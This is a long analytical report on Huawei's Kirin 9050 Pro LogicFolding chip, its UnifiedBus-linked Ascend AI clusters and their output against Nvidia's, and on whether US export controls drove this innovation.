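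The chip analysts Kurnal Insights published photographs on 30 September of two pieces of silicon, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), one holds the computing circuits and the other holds SRAM and caches, which store data the processor will soon need again.

Geekerwan, a Chinese electronics review channel, had a laboratory cut the chip open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the upper layer was made with SMIC's N+3 process and the lower with the older N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 vertical channels carry power and signals up from below. These channels and the empty margins around them take up about 8 percent of the lower layer.

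The layout resembles 3D V-Cache, a design in which the American company AMD bonds extra cache to a processor. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, therefore asked how much logic Huawei was really stacking. According to Geekerwan, each major block spans both layers. In the fastest core, for example, most of the calculating units are in the upper layer, directly above the caches that supply them.

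The Kirin 9050 Pro counts as LogicFolding under the definition in Huawei's paper, which includes memory as well as logic. It is a modest version of the design He Tingbo described in May, which spreads the gates of a single path freely over two layers. She calls this first chip "deliberately conservative". It shows that Huawei can bond two layers closely enough for them to work as one processor, but it is weaker evidence that two full layers of busy logic would work as well.

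### How fast it is

Geekerwan also tested the Mate XT 2 with Geekbench 7, which measures general processor speed. The scores come from 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026).

| Chip | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro (2025) | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 (2024) | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| **Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro (2026)** | **1,813** | **8,159** |
| Apple A17 Pro (2023) | 2,725 | 7,784 |
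| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 (2023) | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro (2025) | 1,596 | 6,802 |

The new chip is 14 percent faster than its predecessor on one core and 20 percent faster on all of them. At the September launch Huawei had claimed 24 and 52 percent, probably compared with the older chip in its previous three-fold phone. In October it claimed just over 23 percent for all cores, close to Geekerwan's result. The scores may be somewhat low because Geekbench 7 wasn't yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, which held back the clock speed during the test, and because a thin folding phone is hard to cool. 快科技 estimates the chip's real performance at 10 to 15 percent above the scores.

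IT之家 reports that Bernstein now puts Huawei about three years behind Apple in phone chips, down from four a year earlier. That matches the results for all cores, where the Kirin is slightly ahead of Apple's 2023 chip. On a single core, that Apple chip is still 50 percent faster. He Tingbo says this is because a task that can't be divided among cores has to run at a high clock speed and voltage, so it gains least from folding.

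The chip does better on graphics and AI. In games it roughly matched Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite while using less power. Its AI processor reached 67.7 trillion operations a second, up from 29 trillion in the previous chip. Geekerwan's tests also provide the best independent evidence that folding saves energy. The main processor used over 30 percent less power than the old one at the same clock speed, even though neither SMIC's process nor the core design had changed much.

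### Whether it overheats

Heat was the main objection after He Tingbo's talk. Two stacked layers of working transistors produce heat in the area of one layer, and heat from the bottom layer has to pass through the top layer to escape. She replied in September with measurements of the new chip.

The formula for the power that a working circuit uses is:

P = activity × C × V² × f

C is again capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock frequency. Shorter wires have less capacitance, so they take less energy to charge. Lowering the voltage helps even more because voltage is squared.

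In her strongest example, the AI processor did the same work as its predecessor with 66 percent less power. Its clock ran 63 percent slower and its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. To keep up at that clock speed it had to do 2.7 times as much in each cycle, and Huawei gave it four large cores in place of one large and two small ones. The extra hardware and the slower clock roughly cancel out, which leaves the voltage:

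(0.55 / 0.85)² ≈ 0.42

Lower voltage alone would therefore explain a 58 percent saving, and shorter wires and other improvements would account for the rest. He Tingbo also attributes more of the savings to lower voltage than to shorter wires. A larger flat chip could achieve much of the same saving, but a phone has little room for one.

Her results for the signal processor are less favourable. It used 25 percent less power than before but took up 40 percent less area, so power per square millimetre rose by 24 percent. She reports that next year's version has already brought that figure below its old level. She also concedes that when the AI, graphics and main processors run at full speed, they use more power per square millimetre than in the old chip. Her claim that the chip runs cooler therefore holds when it does the same work as before, but not at full speed.

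The bond itself may help carry heat away. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) notes that engineers expect it to conduct heat better than solder and its surrounding filler, although this advantage may weaken as the copper pads get smaller. The lower layer of the Kirin 9050 Pro probably also helps, because it is mostly cache, which tends to run cooler than computing circuits. A later chip with busy logic in both layers would be harder to cool.

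### What it costs to make

Each Kirin 9050 Pro uses about 2.4 cm² of silicon, compared with 1.4 cm² for the Kirin 9030. Every folded chip therefore uses more of SMIC's scarce wafer space, though half of its silicon comes from the older process.

IT之家 cites an analyst who expects each layer to have a better yield than the Kirin 9030 Pro because it is smaller. But a factory that bonds whole wafers can't pick out the good chips first, so one bad layer ruins the layer it is bonded to. With 0.3 defects per cm², a flat chip of 1.4 cm² would have a yield of 66 percent, but two bonded layers of 1.2 cm² would have only about 48 percent. The real figure may be better, since N+2 is a mature process and designers can build spare cells into a cache. He Tingbo claims a yield of nearly 100 percent with spare connections, but this seems to refer to the bonding alone.

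Huawei's choice of phones suggests that the chip is scarce. Of the four Mate 90 models, only the two most expensive have it. The Mate 90 Pro has a Kirin 9035, and the standard model has a Kirin 9030. Yu said that more phones would get folded chips and that he hoped China's chip factories would keep increasing their output, according to 快科技's *麒麟9050 Pro首创逻辑折叠技术* (2026). *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro at unchanged price* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports that the first phone with the chip cost no more than its predecessor. But the price of a luxury phone can cover an expensive processor, so it is weak evidence of what the chip would cost in a cheaper phone.

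### Whether any of it is new

Jensen Huang dismissed Huawei's announcement, saying TSMC had had this technology for ten years. In a TechInsights column, *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2026) also found little new in the announcement and took Huang's comment as a polite way of saying that Huawei "has just learned Electrical Engineering".

They are right that the underlying ideas are not new. Chip companies already use hybrid bonding in camera sensors, memory and AMD's processors, and engineers have known for decades that long wires are slow. Huawei has added a much finer pitch than in other companies' processors, and a phone chip whose main blocks all extend over two layers. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents behind LogicFolding. This suggests that at least one competitor sees some value in them, although companies also take licences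 to avoid lawsuits.

TechInsights and another research firm, Counterpoint, raised more practical doubts about cost, heat and design software. The software may be the hardest problem for Huawei to solve. Today's programs plan flat chips. Full folding needs a program that can place any gate in either layer and still make signals arrive on time, even though the two wafers never come out exactly alike. He Tingbo calls such software the most important investment of the next decade and says Huawei has only preliminary versions. The leading suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, so Huawei can't count on buying the software from them.

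LogicFolding does not yet improve Huawei's AI chips, which matter most to the dispute over export controls. The July paper schedules it for the Ascend 990 in about 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Until then, Huawei has to make up for weaker AI chips mainly by connecting more of them.

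## Building AI computers from many weaker chips

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. To make up for this, Huawei connects far more chips than Nvidia and runs them as one machine. "You use five chips? I can use ten," Xu said in a September 2025 interview, according to TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* (2025). He added that the limits of chip manufacturing had forced Huawei to innovate, which was half of his argument when he thanked the United States eight months later.

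### Why the chips need fast links

Foundation models have reached about 5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Liao Heng of HiSilicon said at the press meeting of 17 September 2026, of which LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) carries Huawei's English summary. Even at one byte each, that many parameters would fill the memory of 35 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the chip meant for training. Engineers therefore split a model across a group of chips and run many copies of the group side by side:

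1. Each group works through a different batch of text. Its chips pass partial results to each other throughout, because each holds only a piece of the model.
2. Each group works out how the parameters should change.
3. The groups exchange these changes and average them.
4. Every chip updates its parameters, and the next round begins.

Chips do no useful work while they wait for data. Suppose one round of calculation takes a single chip 1,000 seconds, and exchanging data takes another 0.1 seconds however many chips take part. A thousand chips then need 1.1 seconds and spend 91 percent of it calculating. Ten thousand chips need 0.2 seconds but calculate only half the time, so ten times as many chips finish the round only 5.5 times as fast. A company with weaker chips needs more of them for the same job, so it loses more time to waiting unless the links between them are better.

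Huawei says that a conventional cluster of 100,000 AI chips uses only about 20 percent of its computing power, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила архитектуру UnifiedBus для повышения производительности ИИ-кластеров* (2026). Huawei was advertising a remedy for this, so it had a reason to pick a low number. But Meta also reported a large loss, getting about 40 percent of the theoretical speed from up to 16,000 H100s when it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024.

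### UnifiedBus and Nvidia's two networks

Nvidia uses one network inside a rack and another between racks. In its NVL72 system, a network called NVLink joins 72 chips over copper cables. Data leaving the rack usually crosses to InfiniBand, a slower network with different rules.

Huawei's UnifiedBus uses one set of rules for both. It also connects ordinary processors, memory and storage. It gives all the machine's memory a common system of addresses, so an AI chip can read data from memory in another cabinet without going through that cabinet's main processor. Huawei calls the link a bus, after the wiring inside a single computer, because it is meant to make separate cabinets behave like one computer.

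At the September meeting, Xu said that the newest NVL72 offers 1.8 terabytes a second inside the cabinet but only 0.2 outside it, while UnifiedBus reaches up to 0.8 between cabinets. The Chinese transcript appears in 母 (2026), *华为开创AI时代计算架构*. Nvidia's specifications, as reported by Epoch AI, match Xu's figures for the Blackwell generation. Each chip can send 0.9 terabytes a second and receive another 0.9 inside the cabinet, for a total of 1.8. Outside the cabinet, it gets 0.1 each way. If Xu counted both directions for UnifiedBus too, Huawei's link between cabinets is four times as fast as Nvidia's, but less than half as fast as Nvidia's link inside a cabinet. Nvidia's next version, Rubin, due in the second half of 2026, doubles the speed inside the cabinet.

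Liao added that handing data from NVLink to InfiniBand takes microseconds, while the equivalent step in UnifiedBus takes about 150 nanoseconds, at least ten times less. The gain over a whole transfer between chips may be smaller. In his 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu put the delay between chips in different cabinets at 2.1 microseconds, compared with about 3 for the best existing technology. Küstür (2026) reports in *Huawei UnifiedBus ile milyon NPU’luk yapay zeka kümesi kuruyor* that a year later Huawei was claiming a cut in round-trip delay from 7 microseconds to 2. The size of the improvement evidently depends on which older system Huawei compares it with.

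Connecting many cabinets also requires optical cables, because copper cables work over only about 2 metres at these speeds. Optical cables reach much farther, but the modules that turn electrical signals into light are expensive and fail more often. TMTPost reports that Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never mass-produced it, because of cost, power consumption and reliability. Xu says that Huawei made optical links 100 times more reliable, partly with hardware that detects a fault and switches to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Google also builds at this scale, joining 9,216 of its own AI chips with the help of optical switches, though in a different arrangement.

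The chips in Huawei's larger machine, which has 8,192 of them, can't all communicate at full speed at the same time, according to Epoch AI. The chips in Nvidia's 72-chip rack and Huawei's 384-chip machine can. The larger machine has 64 chips in each rack and 16 racks in each group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches connects eight of these groups. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but messages between distant chips share routes that can become congested. The speed Huawei gives for each chip is the rate at which the chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly at the other end. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well the whole machine communicates. Its claim that a million processors can work as one computer is more believable if it means that they can share memory addresses than if it means that they can match the speed of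 a single computer.

Xu's account of Huawei being forced to develop its own technology fits UnifiedBus better than it fits most of the company's products. Research on UnifiedBus began in 2019, the year the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Xu recalled that Intel had once let Huawei use its rules for connecting processors, but this was later banned, so Huawei had to design its own. It drew on three decades of experience building telephone and data networks, which few other chip designers had.

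### What Huawei has delivered and what it has only planned

| Machine | Maximum number of chips | Speed per chip, each way | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 | 384 Ascend 910Cs | 0.4 TB/s | Over 1,000 delivered |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 Ascend 950DTs | 1.0 TB/s | In testing in September 2026 |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 Ascend 960s | 1.1 TB/s | Planned for 2027 |

Huawei launched the Atlas 900 in March 2025 and rents out computing time on it as CloudMatrix 384. It had installed more than 300 by September 2025, and Xu put deliveries at over 1,000 by September 2026. If each machine held its full 384 chips, Huawei had delivered at least 384,000 chips in them. That is plausible, because Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026.

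The Atlas 900 has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL72 and delivers nearly twice the computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025). It uses four times as much power as Nvidia's system, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease*. Each calculation therefore takes more than twice as much electricity.

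A full Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres. In his 2025 keynote Xu compared it with the Rubin rack that Nvidia was planning for 2026, and said that it would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia was then counting each of its chips as two, because each contains two large pieces of silicon. Counted as whole chips, Huawei would use almost 114 for every one of Nvidia's:

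(8,192 / 72) / 6.7 ≈ 17

By Xu's own figures, then, one Rubin chip does the work of about 17 Ascend 950DTs.

At the September 2026 meeting, Xu said that the 950DT machines were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. In the keynote, Huawei had promised both the chip and the machine for the fourth quarter of 2026, so they are on time or slightly late. The other version of the chip, the 950PR, which Huawei built for running finished models, went into production early in 2026 as planned, but Xu said that the quantity on the market was still modest.

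Huawei also says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, since one cluster would use four-fifths of them. Much of the cluster may still be empty, or it may include other Ascend chips. The estimate could also be too low.

The Atlas 960 exists only on Huawei's roadmap. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has split its chip into two versions and brought the training version forward by three quarters. Thompson (2026), in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*, puts that version's release in early 2027. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the other version will have twice the expected speed in 4-bit arithmetic, the least precise kind.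 Lower precision is one of the few ways to get more calculations from the same silicon, but it helps only with work that doesn't need exact numbers.

### What it takes to match 100,000 H100s

In 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion calculations a second and an Ascend 950DT about 1,000 trillion. Matching 100,000 H100s on paper therefore takes:

100,000 × 1,979 / 1,000 ≈ 198,000 Ascends

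The time chips spend waiting increases the number needed. If, for illustration, the H100s achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed and the larger Ascend cluster achieves 30 percent, Huawei needs about 264,000 chips.

The best evidence on electricity use comes from a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs and estimated that its four main buildings can together supply 286 megawatts to computers. Three were running by November 2026, with about 113,000 Ascend chips, nearly all of them 910Cs. If each building has an equal share of the power, that comes to about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the network. On paper, a 910C has 0.76 times the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so replacing 100,000 H100s would take about 132,000 910Cs and 250 megawatts. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server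 draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s would draw up to roughly 128 megawatts.

Huawei's approach therefore uses about twice as much power as Nvidia's 2022 technology. The ratio may be lower, because 286 megawatts is the power the buildings can supply, not the power they use. The ratio would be higher if the comparison were with Nvidia's current chips.

China probably has enough electricity for this approach. Liao called 200,000 a relatively conservative number of cards for a single Chinese campus to power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues for keeping the export controls but accepts that China at least matches the United States in generating electricity.

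The greater difficulty is that Huawei's strategy makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, and China is short of chips. Even Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has the computing power of only about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is around 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The comparison is less one-sided on cost. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 offers 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but both chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. The 950DT could therefore be good value for work that depends mostly on memory speed, such as writing long answers, if customers can get one.

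### Huawei's total output against Nvidia's

McGuire told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that a country can combine many weaker chips, up to a point, and that quality times quantity is what matters. For 2026, Epoch AI started with memory, which it considers Huawei's tightest limit, and calculated how many chips each source of memory could support. It then converted those chip counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same theoretical speed. The last column below repeats that conversion with rounded values.

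| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

This comes to 1.5 million chips, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

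The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung memory distributors, and calls it highly speculative. But even if Huawei had smuggled enough memory for five times as many 950DTs, its share would rise by less than one percentage point.

Other estimates are similar or lower. McGuire's central case assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. That would give Huawei under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1 percent by 2027. When he doubled Huawei's production, its share was 5 percent in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent from another American think tank, the Institute for Progress.

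Epoch AI now believes that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, matching McGuire's high case. Huawei has apparently beaten his central forecast but is still just as far behind Nvidia, because Nvidia has grown too. Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much about every 12 days in the quarter that ended in July.

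H100-equivalents don't account for memory, links between chips or software. Huawei's software is less mature, so its real output is probably lower than the H100-equivalent figure, although its large machines could recover some of the difference. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other Chinese companies that make AI chips, as well as Google and Amazon, which design large numbers of their own. Accounting for all of this would not come close to closing a gap of 25 to 1.

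### Foundries, yields and memory

Xu expects the Ascend shortage to last until some time after 2029. When asked in September which part of production was causing it, he replied that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the world's. According to 界面新闻, he pointed to the high prices that makers of memory and optical modules can charge. He also said that Huawei serves foreign customers only if they can't buy elsewhere or insist on a second supplier.

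Foundry capacity is probably not the tightest limit, unless SMIC's yields are still poor. SemiAnalysis calculates that the Ascend chips it forecasts would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month, a third of the capacity it expects for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei planned two more dedicated factories for that year. Epoch AI accepts that its projections based on Chinese-made memory would be upper limits if processors ran short before memory.

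High-bandwidth memory is scarce because it is hard to make and because American rules have kept Chinese companies from buying it freely since December 2024. A factory stacks 8 or 12 thin memory dies and connects them through thousands of vertical channels. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer survived 97 percent of the time, 78 percent of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 69 percent of 12-layer ones.

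AI chips need this memory because they have to reread the model's parameters to produce each piece of an answer. A 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, so it can read 80 gigabytes of parameters 50 times a second. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second, so it can read them only 20 times. Processing a user's question requires less memory speed, because the chip can handle many words each time it reads the parameters. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for that stage and keeps its scarce fast memory for the 950DT.

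Huawei describes the memory in both chips as HBM of its own design. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR uses HBM. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. The memory's speed is also closer to that of the cheaper memory used in phones, which the Chinese company CXMT already makes in large quantities.

CXMT is also China's main hope for real HBM. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, estimates that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best, and CXMT probably finds 8-layer stacks easier to make than 12-layer ones. Epoch AI therefore expects this year's 950DTs to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the 144 that Xu announced.

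Until now, foreign memory has covered much of the shortage. Chinese companies bought around 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the 2024 rules took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese factories and smugglers. If it could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

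More memory won't be enough by itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei in 2026, and gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. By 2028 the first gap should shrink to 11, but the second should grow to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197
- 2028: 11 × 9 = 99

Two years of very rapid growth at CXMT would thus only halve the difference in output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, where China produces 18 times as much HBM as in late 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia would make about 100 million in 2028.

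Xu was right that memory is in short supply worldwide, and even Nvidia is considering using less of it in a future chip. But his answer left out the restrictions he had thanked the United States for in May. Nvidia can buy from all three leading producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, while Huawei cannot legally buy from any of them without a licence.

### Which models developers train on Ascend

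Switching to a new chip is easier for running a finished model than for training one. A fault while a model is running may spoil a few answers, but training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and one failure can stop them all.

Huawei trains its own Pangu models on Ascend chips. In 2025 its researchers described Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters trained on 8,192 of these chips. The speech-technology company iFlytek has also trained its Spark models on Ascend, and in January 2026 Zhipu said that it had used only Ascend chips to train its image generator, GLM-Image. iFlytek has been on the Entity List since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025, so they had more reason than most companies to accept unfamiliar hardware.

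DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, has had less success. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's models do run on Ascend, and Stan reports that Huawei has worked with DeepSeek and other companies to adapt their models. Xu said in his 2025 keynote that Huawei's teams spent the first four months of that year making the 910B and 910C keep up with demand for DeepSeek's models.

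Huawei's large machines suit such models rather well. Many of these models contain hundreds of "experts", sections that each handle only some of the text. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and read. The chips then exchange huge numbers of tiny messages, 96 percent of which are two bytes long, according to Huawei. For messages that small, keeping delays short matters more than how much data the connection can carry at once.

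Many developers still prefer Nvidia for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. Huawei has refused to make its chips compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, in case it loses access to CUDA. But the Ascend 950 adds hardware for the style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make programs easier to transfer.

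Xu told reporters in September that the 950DT was doing well in training tests and that a lot of training would move to it from 2027. He didn't name any developer that had committed to using the chip for its next major model.

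## Would it have happened without the sanctions?

Xu's thanks rest on a claim about cause, which no list of Chinese achievements since 2019 can prove. The effect of the export controls is a difference:

effect = what happened − what would have happened without the controls

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the controls (the counterfactual), so they have to estimate it from companies' plans from before the controls, or from similar companies that were not subject to them.

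The controls could have changed the direction of the work by making engineers solve problems they would otherwise have left alone. They could have sped it up by making Chinese companies do sooner what they already planned to do. Or they could have left China with better chips or a stronger industry than it would otherwise have had. A company can change direction and move fast but still end up behind where its old path would have taken it.

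### What was under way before 2019

Huawei began designing its own chips in 1991 and turned the unit into a separate company, HiSilicon, in 2004. It formally started developing Ascend in 2017, according to 南风窗's *韬定律，终于亮剑了* (2026). This magazine article draws on a book by Fang Xingdong, a Zhejiang University researcher who has interviewed more than a hundred Huawei employees. Customers asked why Huawei didn't copy Nvidia, and some people inside the company wanted a chip as much like Nvidia's as possible. Liao Heng's team at HiSilicon insisted on its own architecture, which aimed for the most AI computing per watt instead of the smallest processor, and He Tingbo backed the team. Huawei made that choice two years before the US imposed sanctions on it.

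Huawei had also prepared for American restrictions. In 2019 He Tingbo revealed in a letter to staff that the company had quietly built "spare tyres", or backup plans for this situation, as The Next Web reports. But these were largely chip designs, and HiSilicon still relied on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its best chips. The plans protected Huawei against losing an American chip supplier such as Qualcomm, but were little help when it lost access to TSMC in 2020.

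Beijing's plans were much larger. In June 2014 the government published guidelines that called for mass production of 14 or 16 nm chips by 2020, and that autumn the Big Fund started with 138.7 billion yuan. A year later the government released Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that CEPA, an American think tank, describes as an ambition to dominate global supply chains in strategic sectors. The plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Those targets covered manufacturing in general, but analysts commonly apply them to chips.

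By that measure China was far behind schedule in 2019. The research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China made 15.7 percent of the chips China bought that year, by value, up from 15.1 percent in 2014. At that pace China would have needed about 200 years to reach 40 percent. Chinese-owned companies made only about 6 percent, and foreign companies with factories in China, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, made the rest of the 15.7 percent. China was closer to its technology goal. SMIC began selling 14 nm chips in the last quarter of 2019, just ahead of the deadline, although they brought in only about 1 percent of its wafer revenue.

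Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, thinks Beijing spent its money badly. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, Lu describes three five-year plans of state projects, mostly in universities and research institutes, that pursued individual foreign technologies. None of the projects aimed to connect Chinese companies with each other. When AMEC built China's first etching machines, mainland factories wouldn't buy them, so it had to establish itself by selling to Taiwan. Lu says Chinese chipmakers started buying domestic equipment only after the United States sanctioned them.

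*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) similarly finds that companies in the sectors favoured by Beijing's programme for "strategic emerging industries" gained cash and market value, but their productivity and the quality of their inventions did not measurably improve.

Lu contrasts chips with electric vehicles. China became the world's largest producer of electric vehicles, even though Lu believes chips had received at least as much state support. The comparison partly supports Xu's argument, because it suggests that more money alone would not have rescued the chip industry. But it also shows that Chinese companies can build a complete supply chain without the pressure of an American ban.

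SMIC's 7 nm process, perhaps the best-known Chinese achievement of the sanctions years, also had earlier origins. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC engineer, became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, he wrote that SMIC had finished developing its 7 nm technology and could begin trial production the following April. Washington put SMIC itself on the Entity List the same week. Liang also wrote that work on the hardest parts of 5 nm and 3 nm had begun, and that full development could start once SMIC had an EUV machine. SMIC had ordered one from ASML in 2018 but never received it.

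Liang was defending his record in a quarrel with SMIC's board, so he had reason to sound confident. Still, the letter is the best available evidence of where SMIC was heading. It suggests that without the controls SMIC would have had a 7 nm process at about the same time and would then have moved to EUV. But SMIC might not have sold many 7 nm chips, because Huawei would have stayed with TSMC. The controls eventually brought Huawei to SMIC as a customer, but at first they kept it away. Lu recalls that SMIC didn't dare take Huawei's orders, for fear of being sanctioned too.

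### The path He Tingbo might not have taken

LogicFolding is a better example of work that might not exist without the controls. In May 2026 He Tingbo herself asked whether Huawei would have taken this approach if it could still get the most advanced EUV machines. Her answer, according to 南风窗, was "not necessarily" (不一定).

He Tingbo's statement is weaker than Xu's "no way" (不可能), which came from the same company in the same week. She leads the work and knows what the alternatives were, so her statement is probably the better guide. With EUV machines, Huawei might have postponed or dropped LogicFolding, or developed it alongside smaller transistors.

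She then added that history has no ifs. She said that losing the right to choose had made Huawei face a problem ten years early, one that every chip company will eventually face. If that is true, Huawei would have faced it even with all the EUV machines it wanted, and the controls only made it happen sooner. The United States therefore deserves less credit for the idea of folding circuits if, as she believes, the whole industry will end up doing it. The sanctions would have changed the direction of Huawei's work for about a decade, until other companies adopted the same approach.

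She has good reason to expect such a problem. 南风窗 cites estimates from the consultancy IBS that designing a 3 nm chip costs $581 million, compared with $249 million at 7 nm. As each new node costs more and brings smaller gains, every company has more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

The ten-year figure is harder to defend. AMD's stacked processors show that Huawei's competitors started working on the problem before they had to. They will also have better transistors to stack when they need finer folding. Huawei may be ahead of them in bonding, but that is only one part of the work.

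Fang's account supports the claim that the sanctions caused the change of direction. Fang told 南风窗 that everyone would rather improve chips through a better manufacturing process, because the methods already exist, and that only a company whose supply had been cut off would take a route without precedent. Fang also thinks that without outside pressure, China's technology industry might still be tying itself more closely to the American one every day. Fang has written a sympathetic book about Ascend and may be biased, but one would expect companies to keep relying on American technology if they could buy the best product in the world.

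### What happened to companies on the Entity List

Economists have tried to estimate the counterfactual by comparing companies. Most of them use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change at restricted companies − change at similar unrestricted companies

Suppose a company filed 100 patents a year before it went on the Entity List and 130 a year afterwards, while similar companies went from 100 to 144. The listed company files about 10 percent fewer patents than it probably would have without the listing, even though its managers might well thank Washington for the growth in its filings.

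Actual estimates for listed companies come out close to this invented example. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, identified 182 listed Chinese companies in a worldwide patent database. For their main estimate they took those listed between 2013 and 2019 and weighted the comparison group to resemble them in sector and patent history. The estimated effect was −0.104 on a logarithmic scale:

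e^(−0.104) − 1 ≈ −9.9%

When Cao and colleagues counted frequently cited patents more heavily, the fall was 14.0 percent.

They traced the damage to lost partnerships, because the whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners filed more patents in total after their listing, though mainly because more of them filed any at all. Those already filing showed no significant change. Companies with the largest patent collections in their industries also suffered less, which fits Huawei, one of the world's most prolific patent filers.

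Listing does more obvious harm to the size of a business. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used financial records of private and publicly traded companies from 2012 to 2024. They estimate that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent, but did not significantly change the measures that predict whether a company will survive. These estimates may overstate the damage. The three economists, who work at MITRE, an American research organisation, acknowledge that they could not see whether listed companies had moved business to new affiliates.

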